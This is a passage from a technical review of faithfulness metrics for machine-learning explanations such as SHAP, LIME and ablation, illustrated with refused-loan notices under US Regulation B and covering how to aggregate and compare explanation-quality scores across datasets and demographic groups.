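where π runs over all possible explanations, p(π) is the share of inputs that get explanation π, and q(π) is the share that count as matching it. The first term is sampling noise. The second comes from explanations that are too rare to appear twice in the data. If every input has its own explanation, no sample of any size can distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5.

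Rare explanations can make the estimated consistency too low. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both the classifier and the explanation, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only with 4,300 records. In another test, an explainer that highlighted every word of a movie review had an estimated consistency of 0, although its true consistency was also 1. The estimate was 0.37 for an explainer that highlighted only the first word, and 0.69 for one that highlighted the word with the largest coefficient in the linear classifier.

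Importance vectors hardly ever repeat exactly, so Dasgupta and colleagues rounded SHAP values or kept only part of their information before comparing them.

| Dataset | Unrounded | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Avila | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
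| Chess | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

On Adult, SHAP's estimated consistency ranges from 0.02 to 0.95, depending on the rounding. Dasgupta and colleagues advise trying several rounding methods and choosing the best. That seems risky for comparing explainers, since each could get the rounding that gives it the highest score.

A more basic weakness of the definition is that any explainer is perfectly consistent if its vectors are complete, meaning that their values add up to the model's output minus a constant. This is true even of an explainer that always attributes everything to income. Dasgupta and colleagues use this property to prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, since two inputs with the same vector must have the same output.

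The gradient has the opposite problem. In the loan model, applicants (2, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 0) both have the gradient (1, 2.5, −1), but the model refuses the first and approves the second. The gradient is correct for both, yet its consistency is below 1 because slopes alone don't determine the level of the score. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore note that a gradient explanation also needs to include that level.

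Results also depend on which records' predictions the measure compares. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult records into two groups with different shares of high earners and used the same classifier for both. A rule-based explainer called Anchors had the highest consistency in one group, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.885.

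## Choosing between conflicting scores: the reasons given for a refused loan

For the loan applicant, if the tester replaces one feature at a time, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.667, so the gradient is more faithful by this measure. The Shapley values score better on comprehensiveness with one feature, at 0.684 against 0.330. Anyone who wants to report a single number for faithfulness needs a reason to prefer one of these scores.

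### Conflicts in published results

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained an image classifier and used 10,000 test images to score four explainers and an edge detector that does not use the classifier. When they replaced pixels with the dataset's average color, starting with the highest-ranked, gradient times input scored best. When they started with the lowest-ranked, so that a smaller change in the output was better, gradient times input scored worst and the edge detector was among the best.

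Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to the signs of the importances. Gradient times input and SHAP return negative importances, and the test ranked the most negative pixels lowest. The edge detector benefited because it ranks large patches of one color lowest, and these contain little information.

For SHAP, the two removal scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Because high values are good on one score and low values are good on the other, this positive correlation means that SHAP mostly did badly on one test for the images where it did well on the other, unless the paper reversed a sign. Perhaps some predictions are fragile and change whichever pixels one removes. These results come from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues claim only that such scores can conflict.

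Barr and colleagues wrote a 2023 workshop paper on disagreement among faithfulness scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, found that some scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 explainers by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, varying only the filler that replaces removed pixels. The order depended heavily on whether the filler was noise, a constant color or shuffled pixels. Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a bad reason. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80 percent of the score comes from images that are still unlike real photographs, so the test favors explainers that quickly make the image look normal. Among the fillers tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images.

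The choice of method can also depend on whether the size or the sign of an importance matters more. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a neural network's activity. It compares local importances, which are computed for each input, with global ones. Once feature activity was controlled for, the local importances no longer predicted the size of causal effects better than the global ones, but they still predicted the direction better. The evidence is thin, since most of the associations in the study were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

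### A conflict without measurement error

Estimation errors could cause some of these conflicts, but Shanklin and colleagues use only exact values to prove that three scores can each prefer a different vector. Their example has four yes/no features, all 1 for the explained input and all 0 for the reference. The model score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features present, the model score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

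| Importance vector | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each vector is best on one score. The first vector lists the single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but its top two features contribute almost nothing without the others.

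The model is an ordinary one, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. Confusing slopes with contributions can't explain the reversals either, because every feature differs from its reference by exactly 1, which makes the two equal. But Shanklin and colleagues picked the vectors by hand to produce the reversals, so the proof doesn't show how often real explainers would produce reversals.

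### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues write each score in the same form:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(x, x′, e)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here ν is the rule that generates the comparison inputs x′, ℓ measures how well the model's response at x′ supports the explanation, and A combines these measurements into one number. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of random changes, ℓ is minus the squared gap between the predicted and actual drop, and A is the average. The minus sign makes higher values better.

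The table shows the eight scores in this form, grouped into their three families. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, hasn't come up yet. It is the average drop in the model score as the tester disturbs more and more of the top-ranked features.

| Family | Score | Comparison inputs | Favorable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes to x | The drop matches the predicted drop | Average |
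| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at the reference | The drop rises with the summed importances | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Large drop | One comparison |
| Dependence | AOPC | Top features disturbed, for several n | Large drop | Average |
| Dependence | PGI | Noise on the top features | Large change either way | Average |
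| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | Small drop | One comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion area | Top features restored, for several n | High score | Average |
| Retained support and invariance | PGU | Noise on the other features | Small change either way | Average |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC reward the same response and differ only in their comparison inputs.

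In this form, the rule ν may use the explanation but not the model's outputs, and ℓ may use the model only through its scores at x and x′. ROAR doesn't fit because it trains a new model. AXE is not among the eight, but would fit the third family if scored by the share of matching neighbors. The comparison inputs are then the real applicants closest to x on the top features, and a matching label counts as the favorable response.

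### One requirement with parts left open

Researchers might disagree because they have different concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. One might call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation uses the features it lists, and another if removing those features lowers the model's score. Shanklin and colleagues reject this diagnosis. They argue that all eight scores apply the same standard, which is whether the explanation agrees with the model's outputs at the explained input and the comparison inputs.

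They also reject the idea that the scores are imperfect measures of one quantity. If the scores were, better estimates would bring them together, but the rankings conflict in the four-feature example even though there is nothing to estimate.

In their own view, faithfulness is a single requirement with parts left unspecified. An explanation has to be a definite claim to be accurate, and the vector (12, 3, 2, 1) alone isn't one. It could be a prediction of how far the score drops without each feature, a ranking, or a statement that features 1 and 2 are enough for the prediction. The first reading is exactly right here, and the last is badly wrong. The choice of reading has to depend on what people use the explanation for.

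This seems right about the exact reversals, but the case against competing concepts is weaker. The eight scores share a standard partly because Shanklin and colleagues excluded any score that inspected the model's internal computation, though they do limit their conclusion to scores of the kind they included. Competing concepts clearly exist outside that group. For example, Haufe and colleagues would give a suppressor variable zero importance even if the classifier's output depended on it heavily. Measurement error also occurs, as the noisy infidelity estimates on skin images showed.

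Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of explainers. They think the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. Shanklin and colleagues add that a concrete setting can resolve some of the open choices, and they test this on refused loans.

### What US law requires

A US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the principal reasons, either at once or on request. The refusal is called an "adverse action", and the letter informing the applicant of it is an adverse action notice. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues to implement the act.

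The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rules, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". In the terms used earlier, the reasons must be faithful but need not be plausible. The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

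The rule doesn't specify how many reasons to give, but according to the comment, more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant therefore doesn't see the signs or sizes of the importances. The lender still needs the signs to choose the factors, because a factor with a large negative contribution counted in the applicant's favor and can't be a reason for the refusal.

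Lenders don't have to use a particular method to choose the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, and both select the factors where the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

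The duty still applies in late 2026, but according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew two guidance circulars on these notices on May 12, 2025. One of them, from 2022, had clarified that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page explains. Under that test, a lending policy could be illegal because of its unequal effects on protected groups. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on deliberately unequal treatment.

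### The Wells Fargo method

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for lenders to find the reasons for a refusal. The researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. The method takes the refused applicant's log-odds of default, subtracts those of an approved reference, and divides the difference among the features by Shapley values. This is the single-reference calculation that gave (3, 1.5, 1) for the loan applicant. The reference there was the average applicant, whom the lender would approve.

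Their demonstration uses simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. The model is a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late payments can never lower the predicted risk. It refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. The reference takes the 75th percentile of every feature, after reversing the sign of the age of the customer's credit history, and has a default probability of 0.016.

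One refused applicant had a default probability of 0.294. A short credit history accounted for 59.5 percent of the gap in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for another 31.2 percent. The other refused applicant had a default probability of 0.858. Three of this applicant's four largest contributions came from different measures of late payment, so a notice listing four reasons would have given much the same reason three times.

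Nair and colleagues therefore group closely related features and switch all the features in a group together between the applicant's values and the reference's. This also avoids some off-manifold mixtures, such as an applicant with several overdue accounts but no overdue amount. The second applicant's results show that a group's contribution can differ from the sum of its members' contributions.

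| Group | Sum of separate contributions | Contribution as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Credit history | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilization (share of credit limits in use) | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Inquiries | 0 | 0 |

Grouping features makes the reasons distinct but less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that when a group of revolving-credit features makes a large contribution, the lender can't tell from it whether to cite high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

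Choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values also means choosing a faithfulness score, even if the lender never mentions one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to maximizing a form of faithfulness correlation. Let N be the k factors in the notice, and D a random set of factors, drawn with the KernelSHAP weights, that the tester sets to the reference. The score of the notice is

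corr(s(x) − s(x with D at the reference), |N ∩ D| / k)

where |N ∩ D| is the number of the notice's factors that are in D. For the loan applicant and k = 2, the correlation is 0.76 for debt and missed payments, 0.54 for debt and income, and −0.11 for missed payments and income. The mean Shapley values of these pairs, 2.25, 2 and 1.25, put them in the same order.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

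Shanklin and colleagues argue that explaining a refused loan favors a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, one of the CFPB's own methods uses applicants who barely passed, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. The method allows such a reference, but the one in the demonstration is at 0.016, far from the 0.25 threshold.

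This argument is convincing, but it doesn't determine which reference to use. In the loan model, the two barely approved people in this table lead to opposite notices when used as references.

| Reference (D, M, I) | Log-odds | Shapley values (D, M, I) |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant, (0, 0, 0) | −2.5 | (3, 1.5, 1) |
| High debt, average payment record, (1.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.1 | (0.3, 2.4, 0.4) |
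| Average debt, very low income, (0, 1, −1.9) | −0.1 | (4, 0, −0.9) |

Missed payments are the main reason in the second row but not a reason in the third. Nair and colleagues also mention using the nearest point on the decision boundary as the reference, which shows the applicant the smallest change sufficient for approval. They warn that the boundary is an estimate, and that a reference that differs for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Averaging over many approved references, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does, is less arbitrary than picking one. The same paper cautions that contributions can add up exactly to the gap even if the lender chose unsuitable references.

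### How to treat shared effects

The setting helps less when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Delinquency and inquiries independently raise them by 3 and 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice that gives two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

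A notice that ranked factors by their individual effects would list credit history and utilization first. It would also have a weakness, because correcting one achieves nothing once the applicant has corrected the other.

| Two reasons in the notice | Mean Shapley value | Drop from correcting each alone | Drop from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 3 and 2.5 | 5.5 |
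| Credit history, utilization | 2 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| Utilization, delinquency | 2.5 | 4 and 3 | 7 |

Each notice scores best in one column. Using either the Shapley values or the individual effects, we would not choose the notice that scores best in the last column, comprehensiveness in log-odds.

Shanklin and colleagues also give a case that counts against individual effects. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of 0. If the penalty adds 8 to the log-odds and the other two factors still add 3 and 2.5, a notice that uses individual effects would omit the pair, even though correcting both would remove the penalty. A notice that uses Shapley values would list the pair first, because each has a value of 4.

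They conclude that the law and its purposes don't determine which of these rankings to use. Dividing a shared effect avoids counting it twice, but the rule doesn't define a principal reason as the largest share of a gap. One purpose of the notice is to help applicants find errors, but that doesn't provide a formula for ranking the factors. In this example, the lender could avoid choosing a ranking by listing all four factors, which the CFPB's comment allows. The lender has to choose when more than about four factors matter.

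### From the use to the score

For a lender or an auditor, this suggests settling four things before looking at any scores:

1. What the explanation claims about the model. "These factors make up most of the gap" and "correcting any of these would help" are different claims.
2. Which inputs bear on the claim. The choice includes the reference, whether features change singly or together, and whether only realistic inputs count.
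3. Who will use the explanation. An applicant may want to find a wrong entry, while an auditor may want to know whether the model uses a protected feature.
4. What the applicable rule demands. A notice under Regulation B needs a short list of factors that the model really scored, so errors in the sizes matter only if they change the list.

The claim then determines the score.

| Claim | Suitable score |
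|---|---|
| Each number is the drop in the model score if that feature alone takes its reference value | Infidelity with single-feature replacements |
| The listed factors have the largest shares of the gap | Correlation with Shapley weights |
| Correcting all the listed factors would lower the model score the most | Comprehensiveness |
| The listed factors are nearly enough for the refusal | Sufficiency |
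| Similar people on these factors get the same decision | AXE |

If the lender wants applicants to check their records for a single wrong entry, replacing factors one at a time is the right comparison, and (4, 2.5, 1) is a better vector for the loan applicant than (3, 1.5, 1). The lender should also replace factors in pairs, because replacing only one at a time would miss a penalty that either of two faults can trigger.

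Tomsett and colleagues advise using several scores. This is useful when the scores test the same claim, for example with different random draws, because a conflict then reveals an estimation error. Averaging infidelity with sufficiency would only mix results for two different claims. When the lender settles the claim and the reference also matters, and it should be in advance. Picard and colleagues warn that people can choose a filler to favor a particular explainer, and a lender could choose a reference in the same way to keep an awkward factor off the notice.

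## Combining scores over a dataset

A lender that wants one explainer for all its refusals has to turn many quality scores into one. Rawal and colleagues do this in the usual way, by taking the mean:

Q(X, m, E) = (1/|X|) Σ q_X(x, m, E(x, m))

where x runs over the |X| inputs in the dataset. The formula assumes that every input counts equally, that the inputs in X represent the ones the lender cares about, and that a given value of q means the same for every input.

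The last assumption often fails. For example, PGU tends to be larger near the threshold, where the probability is most sensitive to noise. Two applicants with equally good explanations can therefore have very different PGUs, and the average partly reflects how many applicants are near the threshold.

### Which inputs, and how many features

A lender that explains only refusals should average explanation scores only over refusals. If it approves 95 percent of applicants, an average over all applicants mostly reflects explanations that nobody will receive.

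Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three explainers on 32 datasets. For each dataset they trained three models, then picked up to five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three got wrong. This selection suits their question of whether explanations get worse when predictions are wrong, but it leaves out every input on which the models disagree. Many of those are probably borderline cases, which applicants have the most reason to contest.

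Scores based on the top-n features also need a value of n. Rawal and colleagues avoid choosing one by computing the score for every n and taking the area under the curve, which makes the result depend on the whole ranking. For the refused loan applicant, comprehensiveness looks like this:

| Ranking | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Mean over n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.770 | 0.877 | 0.777 |
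| Gradient | 0.330 | 0.770 | 0.877 | 0.659 |

The rankings differ only at n = 1, so averaging over n cuts the gap to a third. With 100 features, the first four values of n would make up only 4 percent of the average. A lender whose notices list four reasons should use the score at n = 4 and treat the average over n as a supplement.

The amount of text an explanation selects can also change which method scores higher. *ICE* (2026) scored explanations of the language model GPT-2 on German text. When the explanation selected 10 percent of the text, the gradient had a win rate of 54.5 percent and attention-based importances had 47.2 percent. At 50 percent, the gradient had 42.0 percent and attention-based importances had 66.6 percent.

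### Direction and scale

Before combining different measures, the evaluator has to make sure that higher is better for all of them or lower is better for all of them. Rawal and colleagues reverse the sign of PGU so that higher is always better, while Pereira and colleagues reverse the sign of their faithfulness measure so that lower is always better. A reader who moves from one paper to the other could easily mistake the worst explainer for the best.

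When a score is a fraction of a total, averaging the fractions can give a different result from adding up the parts and totals before dividing. Suppose one applicant's log-odds exceed the reference by 5 points, and the top feature accounts for 1 of them. Another applicant's log-odds exceed it by 0.5 points, and the top feature accounts for 0.4. The fractions are 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5, but adding up the points first gives 1.4 / 5.5, or about 0.25. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found the same effect when testing circuits, which are small parts of a language model believed to carry out a particular task. Averaging before converting to percentages gave lower scores than averaging the percentages.

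Measures with different ranges are often converted to z-scores, which subtract the mean over all the explainers in the comparison and divide by their standard deviation. Rawal and colleagues use z-scores to plot their measures side by side. This is harmless for ranking explainers on one measure, because the order stays the same. If we average z-scores over several measures, however, a new explainer can reverse the order of two old ones. In this invented example, explainer J joins a comparison of F, G and H:

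| Explainer | AXE | PGI | Mean z-score without J | Mean z-score with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| G | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.06 | −0.61 | −0.44 |
| J | 0.80 | 0.02 | | −0.80 |

G leads at first because its advantage over F on PGI is large compared with the spread of the PGI scores. J's very low PGI more than doubles that spread, so G's advantage counts for less and F takes the lead, even though neither F's explanations nor G's have changed.

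A scale with fixed end points avoids this. We could set 0 to the score of a random ranking and 1 to the best score any ranking achieves. For the loan applicant's comprehensiveness at n = 1, those two scores are 0.362 and 0.684, so the Shapley values get 1 and the gradient gets −0.10. For some applicants every ranking scores about the same, and dividing by a range close to zero would produce huge values. Averaging the scores and the end points over the dataset before dividing is safer.

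### Weights and spread

Suppose a lender compares explainers A and B on 100 refused applicants, 90 of them easy cases and 10 near the threshold.

| Explainer | 90 easy cases | 10 near the threshold | Plain mean | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.845 | 0.825 |

Explainer A wins on the plain mean, but B wins easily if both groups count equally. They tie when cases near the threshold have a weight of one seventh. The right weight depends on how often the lender will need to explain decisions in those cases. If applicants near the threshold file half of all complaints, equal weights are about right.

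*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses group weights for a related problem, measuring whether a model's expressed confidence matches its internal confidence. It sorts the model's answers into bins by internal confidence, averages within each bin, and then averages the bins equally so that the most common confidence level doesn't dominate the score. This weighting makes the score noisier, since a small group's mean rests on few cases. In the loan example, each applicant near the threshold counts nine times as much as an easy one.

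The lender could have seen the problem with A from the spread of the scores, even without groups. One in ten of A's explanations scores 0.20, while none of B's scores below 0.80. The medians, 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, don't show this. A low percentile, or the share of explanations below some acceptable level, is more informative here. The circuits study found a real example, a well-known circuit that was faithful on average but not for many individual inputs. Burger's surrogates had the same problem within a single neighbourhood.

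### Differences between groups of people

If the poorly explained applicants mostly belong to one sex or race, the average also hides unequal treatment. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the patient's hospital or zip code. If the explanations reveal this only for men, doctors will correctly distrust the model's predictions for men but wrongly trust its predictions for women.

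Dai and colleagues tested for such differences between the sexes in German Credit and a dataset of student performance, and between races in COMPAS. They explained a logistic regression and a neural network with six explainers. They measured PGU, agreement with the coefficients (for the logistic regression only), stability under small changes, consistency between runs, and the number of features with notable importance. They repeated everything on five random splits of the data and used a rank test to compare the five averages for one group with the five for the other.

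The groups differed significantly in 30 of 162 combinations, or 18.5 percent. For PGU, they differed in 11 of 36, seven of which involved the neural network. The groups differed on at least one measure in 20 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and explainer, and on only one measure in half of those 20, so equal scores on one measure don't show that the groups are equal on the others.

That is more than the five or so false alarms that a rank test on two sets of five averages would give by chance in 162 independent comparisons. But the five splits reuse the same records, so the p-values are probably too small. The PGU differences may also come from the model. If one group has more people near the threshold, its PGU will be higher even if the explanations are equally good. Scoring random importances separately for each group would show how much of the difference comes from this.

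Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes of such gaps. Their quality score is the share of people for whom LIME's linear model gives the same label as the classifier. With Q for everybody and Q_j for group j, they use two summaries:

largest gap from the average = max_j (Q − Q_j)

mean gap between groups = average of |Q_i − Q_j| over all pairs of groups

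For explainer A, with the easy and difficult cases as the groups, the largest gap from the average is 0.675 and the mean gap is 0.75. If 90 of the 100 cases had been difficult, the mean gap would still be 0.75, but the largest gap from the average would be only 0.075. The largest gap from the average therefore shrinks almost to zero when the badly served group is the majority.

This seems to have happened on the Adult census data. The gap between men and women was 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model, but the largest gap from the average was only 1.5 to 2.5. We would expect this if explanations were worse for men, who make up about two thirds of the records.

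In simulations with 20,000 people, Mhasawade and colleagues varied one possible cause of the gaps at a time. Changing the disadvantaged group's share of the training data produced gaps of at most 1.6 points, while changing how a feature related to the outcome in that group produced gaps of up to 27.6 points for a neural network. This suggests that collecting more records from a minority won't always fix the problem. It also qualifies a healthcare study cited in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which found less faithful and less stable explanations for minority patients and attributed this to their small share of the training data.

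The largest numbers come from text classifiers. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six explainers on five language models with seven measures. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4 percent showed a significant difference between male and female inputs. In 54.8 percent, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. The differences persisted in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that were identical except for words like "he" and "she". Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explainers are mainly responsible.

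That conclusion doesn't follow, because the task in those experiments was to classify the gender in the sentence. A classifier could answer "female" when it finds a female word and "male" otherwise. Removing that word would reverse a "female" prediction, but removing words would never reverse a "male" one. Comprehensiveness would then be high for female sentences and zero for male ones, even with perfect explanations. The results on a text version of COMPAS, where the model predicts reoffending, are better evidence, with a significant difference in 63 percent of runs that used comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

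Group differences can also arise without any reference to the group. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied prose explanations written by a language model. The model made mistakes with certain feature values regardless of the person's group, and those values were more common in some groups. An auditor should therefore compare people with similar feature values and probabilities, as well as whole groups.

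### Rare classes and withheld explanations

If one class makes up 1 percent of the data, an explainer could score 0 on that class and 0.9 on the rest and still average 0.891. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that predicts frost damage in Poland, with frost events in 1 percent of the records. They measured how stable the ranking of features was under small changes to the input. Switching from realistic changes to random noise affected the scores for frost events much more than those for ordinary days. They recommend evaluating the rare class separately. Because they measured stability, the result doesn't show that explanations of frost events were less faithful, but an average can hide low scores on a rare class whichever measure is used.

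Another response to a poor explanation is to withhold both it and the prediction, as the system by Stradiotti and colleagues does. The system learns from examples that people have labelled good or bad to estimate an explanation's quality from its importance vector and its faithfulness and stability scores. The quality cut-off can depend on how many cases staff have time to handle.

Stradiotti and colleagues report the probability that a good explanation gets a higher estimate than a bad one; random guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.67 to 0.99 on five datasets with simulated judgments. It was only 0.64 with real judgments from soccer fans, who rated explanations of 1,050 predictions about whether a shot would score. The classifier's confidence was a poor substitute for these estimates, at 0.46 for the soccer shots and 0.24 on a dataset of sleep recordings, where more confident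 predictions tended to have worse explanations.

Withholding explanations also changes which inputs Q is computed over. If explainer A withheld its ten worst explanations, its mean would rise from 0.875 to 0.95, widening its lead over B, but no applicant near the threshold would get an explanation from it. A dataset score after withholding therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the share of cases withheld and the groups they came from.

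### Checking the comparison

A random explainer provides a baseline for the score. Suppose that random importances score 0.90 on the lender's easy cases and 0.15 on those near the threshold. A is then only 0.05 better than random in both groups, while B is 0.05 worse on easy cases and 0.65 better on difficult ones. Most of A's 0.95 comes from the cases being easy. The random explainer has to select as many features as the explanations do, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* matches the number of words. The guidelines for Quantus also recommend using a random explanation to check the measure itself, since a measure that doesn't score it differently from the others isn't working. AXE's comparison with PGI and PGU showed that established measures can fail this check.

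When two explainers have similar scores, the evaluator should compare them on the same inputs and look at the difference for each input. If one explainer were 0.02 better for every applicant but scores varied widely between applicants, the advantage could be hard to detect from two separate averages. It would be clear from the paired differences.

We then use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the mean difference between A and B. We draw 100 applicants at random with replacement from the lender's 100, compute the mean difference, and repeat this many times. A sample with K applicants near the threshold has a mean difference of 0.10 − 0.007K. The middle 95 percent of these differences run from −0.012 to 0.065, and B wins in about 7 percent of samples. So A's lead on the plain mean is uncertain, even if the lender considers that mean the right summary.

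*ICE* computes its 95 percent intervals from 200 resamples, so only five resamples fall beyond each end. Using several thousand would take little extra computation, because the quality scores don't need recomputing. *ICE* also corrects for testing many examples by limiting the expected share of false positives among its significant results to 10 percent. A similar correction would have improved Dai and colleagues' analysis, which used 162 tests.

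A bootstrap over applicants captures only the variation that comes from the choice of applicants. SHAP's sampling, the noise in a measure like PGI, and the training of the model add further variation. The evaluator can estimate the variation from each by repeating that step while holding the others fixed. Pereira and colleagues used the same inputs for every explainer, which makes the comparison fair, but they drew those inputs only once, so their results don't show how much another draw would have changed the averages.

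The measure also needs testing. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), which introduced the MetaQuantus framework, proposes two tests. A quality score should hardly change after a minor change to its inputs, and it should change a lot after a disruptive one that replaces an input with something random. For AXE, a minor change might alter the applicants' incomes slightly, and a disruptive one might shuffle the importances among the features.

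These tests can reveal a broken measure, but passing them doesn't prove that the measure captures faithfulness. A score for agreement with human annotations measures plausibility, yet it could pass both tests when the importances are disturbed. Randomizing the classifier would reveal the problem, because the score would stay the same as long as the importance vector did.

### How SHAP, LIME and ablation compare

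Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (occlusion with average values as the reference) on logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees. They grouped the results into ten bands by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive performance. The table gives the lowest and highest band averages for inputs that all the models classified correctly. It shows the faithfulness estimate with its sign restored, so higher is better in that row.

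| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (low is good) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (low is good) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

The faithfulness estimate checks whether the importances match the changes in the prediction when the tester perturbs features. Feature ablation scores highest by a wide margin, but Pereira and colleagues point out that it relies on perturbations similar to the test's, which can raise its score. Selectivity removes features in order of importance, like a deletion curve. The explainers' selectivity scores never differ by more than 0.05 within a band. Since the comparison has no random explainer, we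 can't tell whether all three are good or the measure can't separate them.

The two sensitivity measures capture how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, on average and in the worst case. This is a test of stability, so it can't show which explainer is more faithful. LIME has the lowest maximum sensitivity in every band. On average sensitivity, LIME and feature ablation each rank first in five bands, and Kernel SHAP always ranks last. Kernel SHAP's results may partly reflect its settings, because Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. With so few samples, its importances would probably vary between runs even on the same input.

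Depending on the measure, feature ablation is therefore first, practically tied with LIME, or far behind it. An average over all four rows would mostly reflect how many faithfulness and stability measures the benchmark happened to include.

### A reporting checklist

The second half of Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers sample sizes and random seeds, a test of whether the importances change when the model's weights are randomized, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Their example entry for a credit model reports an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise of 0.1. Without a random explainer's score or any measure of spread, a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. For a score over a dataset, the report should also include the items below. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns that some methods of evaluating faithfulness are easy to manipulate, so the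 evaluator should settle the first five items before seeing any results.

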